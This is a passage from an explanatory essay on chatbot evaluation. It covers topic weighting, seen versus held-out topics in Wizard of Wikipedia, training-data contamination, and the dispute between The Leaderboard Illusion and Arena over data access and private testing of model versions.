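Reweighting makes the result somewhat less precise. If 1,000 votes are split evenly between the two kinds of subject, reweighting them to 20/80 gives a result about as precise as one from 735 votes collected in that mix. The loss is much greater when an important subject is rare in the data. If only 50 of the 1,000 votes are about controversial subjects but these make up half of real use, the result is only as precise as one from about 190 votes collected in the right mix. If nobody discussed a subject, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

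There may be no single correct mix of topics, because developers, teenagers and retired people ask chatbots for different things. Jung and colleagues therefore built a website where people select the categories they care about, set the weights themselves and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten people who had experience of developing or evaluating AI models. Their reactions suggest that the website makes rankings easier to understand, but such a small study can't show that it helps people choose better models. Users could also adjust the weights until their favourite model ranks first.

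Letting judges choose the topic avoids the organisers' bias but introduces the judges' own. They mostly pick subjects they like, and they often stay with small talk, as Doğruöz and Skantze found in the Meena data. The two researchers suggest calling the chatbots of the time "small talk" systems rather than "open-domain" ones, and testing them on other kinds of conversation as well. In a small pilot study, they collected several kinds of conversation, some between two people and some between a person and a chatbot. Readers preferred those between people, because the chatbot was incoherent in most of the kinds tested. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2022, but testing them on several kinds of conversation would still reveal weaknesses that small talk hides.

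On public sites, some visitors also come more to test the chatbots than to talk to them. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?", a well-known trick question for language models. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". The replies to these often barely differed, but visitors still picked a winner 79 per cent of the time, which adds noise to the ranking. The paper on *compar:IA* lists the mix of prompts and the self-selection of visitors among the limits of its leaderboard, and calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive".

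Free and assigned topics work best together. Researchers can use assigned topics to measure each chatbot's win rate on subjects that people rarely raise in a test, and then use records of free conversations to decide how much weight each subject gets in the overall result. Those records should come from people who use chatbots for their own purposes, because paid judges who have to think of something to say will talk about books and pets more often than people with a problem to solve.

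## Topics seen in training and topics held out

A comparison in which every chatbot gets the same topics can still be unfair if one of them was trained on those topics. Suppose chatbot X was trained on hundreds of conversations about cats and chatbot Y on none. When a judge brings up cats, X can repeat something a person wrote in one of those conversations, while Y has to compose a reply. X will probably win, and it may well be the better partner for someone who wants to talk about cats. But the win is weak evidence of how the two would compare on beekeeping, a topic absent from both training sets.

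Researchers compare a system's scores on seen topics, which occur in its training conversations, with its scores on held-out topics, which they leave out of those conversations. They do this to find out how much of a score comes from recall.

### The Wizard of Wikipedia experiment

Dinan and colleagues made separate test sets for seen and held-out topics in Wizard of Wikipedia, their collection of conversations in which one speaker could read Wikipedia. The training conversations covered 1,247 topics. One test set had 965 new conversations about 533 of those topics, and the other had 968 conversations about 58 held-out topics. The held-out topics included Ireland, showers, dairy farming and American football, so they weren't obscure.

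Two of the four chatbots that talked to judges generated their replies word by word. The other two were retrieval systems, which pick each reply from the training conversations. Those conversations contain about 130 lines per topic on average, so a retrieval system has plenty to choose from when the topic was seen in training, as steak was. For a held-out topic such as Ireland, it has to use lines written about something else.

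#### Picking the right reply

In the first test, which needed no judges, a retrieval system was given the conversation so far and had to pick the human expert's actual reply from 100 candidates. The other 99 were chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of times it succeeded.

| System | Seen topics | Held-out topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word matching | 17.8 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Neural network trained on these conversations | 60.8 | 25.5 | 35.3 |
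| The same, also trained on Reddit | 79.0 | 54.0 | 25.0 |
| Best system, which also searches Wikipedia | 87.4 | 69.8 | 17.6 |
| Best system, given the passage the expert used | 92.3 | 83.1 | 9.2 |

The network trained only on these conversations was less than half as accurate on held-out topics as on topics seen in training. Adding posts from the discussion site Reddit to its training data doubled its accuracy on held-out topics, presumably because the posts also cover topics such as Ireland and American football. Adding Wikipedia search narrowed the gap further.

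Part of the drop may come from the test, since even word matching did slightly worse on held-out topics. There were only 58 held-out topics, so if the wrong candidates came from the same test set, a conversation about Ireland would have one or two wrong candidates also about Ireland. With 533 topics, it would usually have none. But the drop is far too large to be chance, because even if accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across topics, an average over 58 topics would have a standard error of only 1.3 points.

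#### What the judges thought

The judges' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, are much less clear. The last column shows the change for each chatbot minus the change for human partners.

| Partner | Seen topics | Held-out topics | Change | Change relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with Wikipedia | 3.43 | 3.14 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| Retrieval without Wikipedia | 3.33 | 3.12 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
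| Generation with Wikipedia | 2.92 | 2.93 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Generation without Wikipedia | 2.11 | 2.54 | +0.43 | +0.22 |
| Person | 4.13 | 4.34 | +0.21 | |

The best retrieval system lost 0.29 points, but one of the generating systems gained 0.43. Of the 546 conversations, 100 were between people, but Dinan and colleagues don't give the number behind each average. If the rest were evenly divided, each chatbot had about 56 conversations on each kind of topic. The ratings of the best retrieval system had standard deviations of 1.10 and 1.31, so the standard error of its drop is:

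√(1.10² / 56 + 1.31² / 56) = 0.23

The 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of 0.74 to a gain of 0.16. Even if each average came from 100 conversations, the p-value would be about 0.09. Reliably detecting a drop of this size would take around 270 conversations on each kind of topic.

The human partners hadn't trained on either set of topics, yet judges rated conversations with them about 0.21 points more enjoyable on the held-out topics. Those topics may have been more fun to discuss. If so, the retrieval system should have gained about as much, and its 0.29-point loss understates the effect of topics it hadn't trained on. The gap between it and the human partners grew from 0.70 points to 1.20.

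This correction changes the best estimate considerably but also adds the uncertainty of the human ratings. The extra 0.50 points has a standard error of about 0.31, so chance could still explain it. The people also tended to use the topic to start small talk, while the chatbots recited facts about it, so a topic that is pleasant for small talk is not necessarily easy for a chatbot to explain.

Comparing the chatbots with one another avoids that problem. On average, the two retrieval systems lost 0.25 points on held-out topics and the two generating systems gained 0.22. The difference of 0.47 has a p-value of about 0.05, and it is plausible because only the retrieval systems depend on ready-made sentences. The evidence is still weak, because many comparisons were possible and this one stands out only after looking at the results.

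The four chatbots ranked in the same order on both kinds of topic, but the gap between best and worst shrank from 1.32 points on seen topics to 0.60 on held-out ones. The best retrieval system's lead over the generating system with Wikipedia also shrank, from 0.51 to 0.21. Testing only on seen topics would have produced the same winner but probably overstated its lead.

Judges may also have missed mistakes. When one person asked the best retrieval system where to go in Ireland, it recommended Thrace, Crete and the Ionian Islands, which are in Greece. The person replied that they knew nothing about the Ionian Islands. Ratings of how much people liked a conversation won't reliably reflect this kind of error. The system's word overlap with the topic's Wikipedia article did fall, from 23.4 on topics seen in training to 16.3 on held-out topics, on a scale of 0 to 100, while human partners' overlap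 barely changed.

### When the training data cover much of the web

Later chatbots had much smaller gaps on the same two test sets. *Knowledge Enhanced Fine-Tuning for Better Handling Unseen Entities in Dialogue Generation* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared systems by perplexity, which is lower when a system gives a higher probability to the reply a person actually gave. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as choosing between 20 equally likely words. One of the 2018 systems went from 66.5 on seen topics to 103.6 on held-out ones, a rise of 56 per cent. Cui and colleagues' own system went from 13.4 to 14.9, a rise of 11 per cent. Perplexities aren't strictly comparable between systems that divide text into words differently, but the improvement is large.

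Better methods probably explain some of the small gap between seen and held-out topics. But the system started from a version of Facebook's Blender already trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples. Although dairy farming and American football were missing from the Wizard training conversations, the chatbot had almost certainly been trained on text about them elsewhere. A small gap on these topics therefore doesn't prove that it could handle unfamiliar ones.

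Cui and colleagues give an example of Blender responding to a topic it had not seen in training. Its Reddit data ended in 2019, before anyone had written about COVID-19. When told "I've tested positive for COVID-19", it replied "That's great news", apparently because it took "positive" in the everyday sense.

Today's models learn from far more text than earlier ones, and their developers rarely publish a list of what it includes, so outsiders can't confirm that a topic is missing from the training data. Most topics people enjoy discussing will be in it. Organisers therefore have to settle for weaker ways of holding topics out. They can use events that happened after training, keep their topics private, let judges invent topics on the day, or choose a kind of conversation the developer hasn't trained the model for.

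#### New events

A model can't learn about events that happen after its training ends. Cui and colleagues used this fact to build a small test from 407 conversations about 40 topics that were trending on Reddit in 2021. Almost half of the topic words had no Wikipedia entry, so searching an encyclopedia often wouldn't have helped either.

Web search is now the main way chatbots get information about held-out topics. A chatbot that looks up yesterday's election before answering may do very well, but the test then measures search more than conversation. Organisers can switch search off, but they would then be testing something different from what people use.

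Training dates are another difficulty. If Y finished training three months after X, its training data may include extensive coverage of an event that is absent from X's. Only events after the newest system's cut-off are new to every system, which leaves few topics, mostly from the news. These topics also have to be replaced for the next round, because newer models will have been trained on text about them. Even a recent event is only partly new. An election result may be missing from the training data, but the data will include conversations about earlier elections.

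#### Private topic lists

If organisers keep the list of topics private, they can give every system the same topics and reuse them later. They can also choose a sensible range of subjects instead of whatever is in the news. A company that evaluates its own chatbot can do the same by keeping the list from the people who train the chatbot.

*HAL*, the study in which judges decided which chatbot felt more human, shows how to divide descriptions between training and testing. The researchers started with 500 short descriptions of invented people and set aside 25 for the human evaluation before expanding each description into four related ones. If they had expanded them first, one version of a person could have ended up in training and a near-copy in the test.

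The division is still limited because the 100 descriptions in the human evaluation came from only 25 starting points, so they are less varied than 100 independent descriptions would be. The patients in the test were new to the chatbot, but they were created in the same way as those in training. The chatbot had also already been trained to talk as a patient, in conversations that were all about visits to a doctor.

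With most commercial chatbots, a list of held-out topics stops being fully private at its first use, because the judges' messages go to the company's computers. The company may have promised not to train on them, but organisers usually can't verify this. Organisers can avoid this problem with an open model by running it on their own machines. Judges can also post topics online, and the longer a list is in use, the more people have seen it.

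*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit by OpenAI of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up. On a newer test that used private code, leading models initially scored about 23 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent on the old one. But the new problems were also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation alone. Old and new lists of conversation topics can also differ in difficulty, so it helps to have human partners discuss both.

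#### Topics that judges write on the day

One attraction of Arena is that judges think of their questions during the test, so nobody can have trained a model on that exact test beforehand. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. About 75 per cent of each day's prompts (users' messages to the models) weren't similar to any from an earlier day. Fewer than 1 per cent of prompts appeared in popular public tests.

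But some users send the same prompts. About 2.1 per cent of the prompts were greetings, and the release of a new model brought many familiar trick questions, such as whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an independent study of Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by about 20 per cent. Of the prompts from December, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 per cent counting near-identical ones.

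A developer who had saved the December prompts could prepare a model for some of January's. If 9 per cent of prompts are repeats and preparation raises an otherwise average model's win rate on them from 50 to 60 per cent, its overall win rate rises to 50.9 per cent, a gain of about 6 points on Arena's scale. That is a small advantage, but the top models are often only a few points apart. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena strengthened its filter for duplicates in July 2025. It now keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes about 10 per cent of all votes.

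New wording also doesn't make a topic new. A request for a cover letter for a job at a zoo may be unique, but models have seen many cover letters in training. Voters also have particular interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that in one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A developer who knows these interests can prepare for future questions without having seen them.

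#### A kind of conversation the developer hasn't practised

Organisers can hold out a whole kind of conversation. If a company has trained its chatbot mainly on short factual questions, a long talk about whether to move house would be a better test of whether its skills carry over. Memorised sentences help very little there, so this is probably the most informative kind of holdout for an open-domain chatbot.

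It is also the hardest to arrange, because organisers don't know which topics each company has trained its chatbot on, and these differ between companies. Once a test becomes important, developers have an incentive to train for it, even if the individual questions stay secret.

### Training for Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examines how far this could happen on Arena. It covers about two million comparisons and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. Arena also had an interest in disputing it.

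#### Who receives the prompts

A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the model answers on Arena, so it learns more about what visitors ask when its models appear more often. From the number of comparisons, the researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7 per cent in total, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9 per cent.

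Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each company's models. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 per cent. Entering several versions of a model also brings in more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

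These are estimates of what companies could have collected. They don't show that OpenAI or Google trained on it.

#### What the data are worth

To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a fairly small Cohere model for the same length of time. One version's training examples included none from Arena, another's included 30 per cent and the third's 70 per cent, with the rest coming from Cohere's own collection. Each version then answered ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. The language model GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

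| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The study reports this as a relative gain of 112 per cent, but it only brought the model level with Llama. Most of the improvement came from the first 30 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve.

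This is a modern counterpart of the Wizard experiment, with the advantage that the test stayed the same and only the training changed. Training on Arena questions clearly helped the model answer similar questions, but it is less clear whether what it learned was specific to Arena. Cohere's own collection focused on following instructions, mathematics, programming and different languages, so the Arena examples may have taught the model how to answer an ordinary user, which would help in many other conversations. A fourth version trained on conversations from a different site would have helped to separate these explanations. MMLU can't do so, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure conversation.

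#### Testing many versions in private

Companies could also enter several unreleased versions, look at the scores and release whichever they liked. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. They found no private versions from universities.

Choosing the highest of many scores produces an inflated number even when all the versions are equally good. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of σ points, the best of N versions will on average lie above their mean by:

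- 0.56σ for 2 versions
- 1.54σ for 10 versions
- 2.25σ for 50 versions

How much this matters depends on σ. With 3,000 votes per version, luck alone gives a σ of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These would require a σ of roughly 65 and 27 points respectively, which is possible only if the versions really differ.

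The researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice on the live site, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of about ±20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

A lucky score on Arena will fall once new votes come in, but the advantage lasts if a company picks the version that Arena's visitors truly prefer. Whether that version is also better for other people depends on how closely their conversations resemble those on Arena.

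Meta's Llama 4 is an example from April 2025. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta had entered an experimental version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update their rules.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputes much of the study. Its staff calculate that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points expected from luck alone. They also point out that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlap, that any company may test several versions, and that the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. By their count, they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

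Arena has the better argument about the size of the advantage from luck, but its figure leaves out real differences between versions. If a company makes 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the best would gain it almost 40 points that new voting would not remove. Arena's staff consider this an improvement in the model. In a first reaction quoted by The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if Arena's visitors and questions are typical, but otherwise the company has partly trained for the test.

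Arena's staff are also right that the 112 per cent gain was measured on ArenaHard, where a language model is the judge, and can't be read as a gain on Arena itself. Still, training on real visitors' questions very likely helps at least a little with later visitors' questions.

The two sides in the dispute over data shares have similar figures and mainly disagree about whether the division is fair. Arena objects that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the data, not 8.8 per cent, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The study puts their share at 8.9 per cent and that of open-weight models at 29.7 per cent, which together make 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's count. Arena shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way, and those models mostly come from large companies.

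### What has changed since

The researchers asked Arena to publish every private score, limit the number of private versions, retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose models for comparison more evenly, and list all retired models.

Arena has done the last of these. The study had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, but only 47 were on the official list. LMArena began a public list of retired models in June 2025 under an earlier set of rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In the same rules, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could recalculate it.

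Retiring a model from Arena can affect the rankings because the topics change over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, but a retired model keeps a score based on the older mix. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, in which the more common kind changed halfway through. Retiring one model at that point altered the final order of all four. Arena gives extra weight to models with few comparisons, but this doesn't show how a retired model would have handled the newer topics.

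The mix changed again in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary single-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These chats contain longer, harder questions and more programming. A model also had an advantage in them when the earlier replies came from the same company's model, and Arena now corrects for this.

Private testing continues, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside over 400 public models. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions, with no fixed limit, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before it has a stable score. Arena still gives companies conversation data to help improve their models. The older rules capped this data at 20 per cent of the votes for an unreleased model, but the current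 ones have no stated percentage.

The main safeguard against lucky scores is a "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced in September 2025. A model that was tested anonymously keeps the label until it has enough new votes after its release. In its reply to the study, Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The actual rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

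The number of votes matters if the old ones still count. Suppose a model's score is 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes. It would still be about 8 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point too high after 39,000. Leaving out the private votes would remove the error immediately.

Arena also has more to lose than it did in 2025. Its paid evaluation service had reached an annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). If the companies on the leaderboard are among its main customers, stricter limits on private testing could cost it money.

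Publishing more data would make access fairer by letting small laboratories study the same questions as large ones, but everyone could also train on those questions, so future tests would be less new to the systems. In July 2025, for example, LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from the previous three months.
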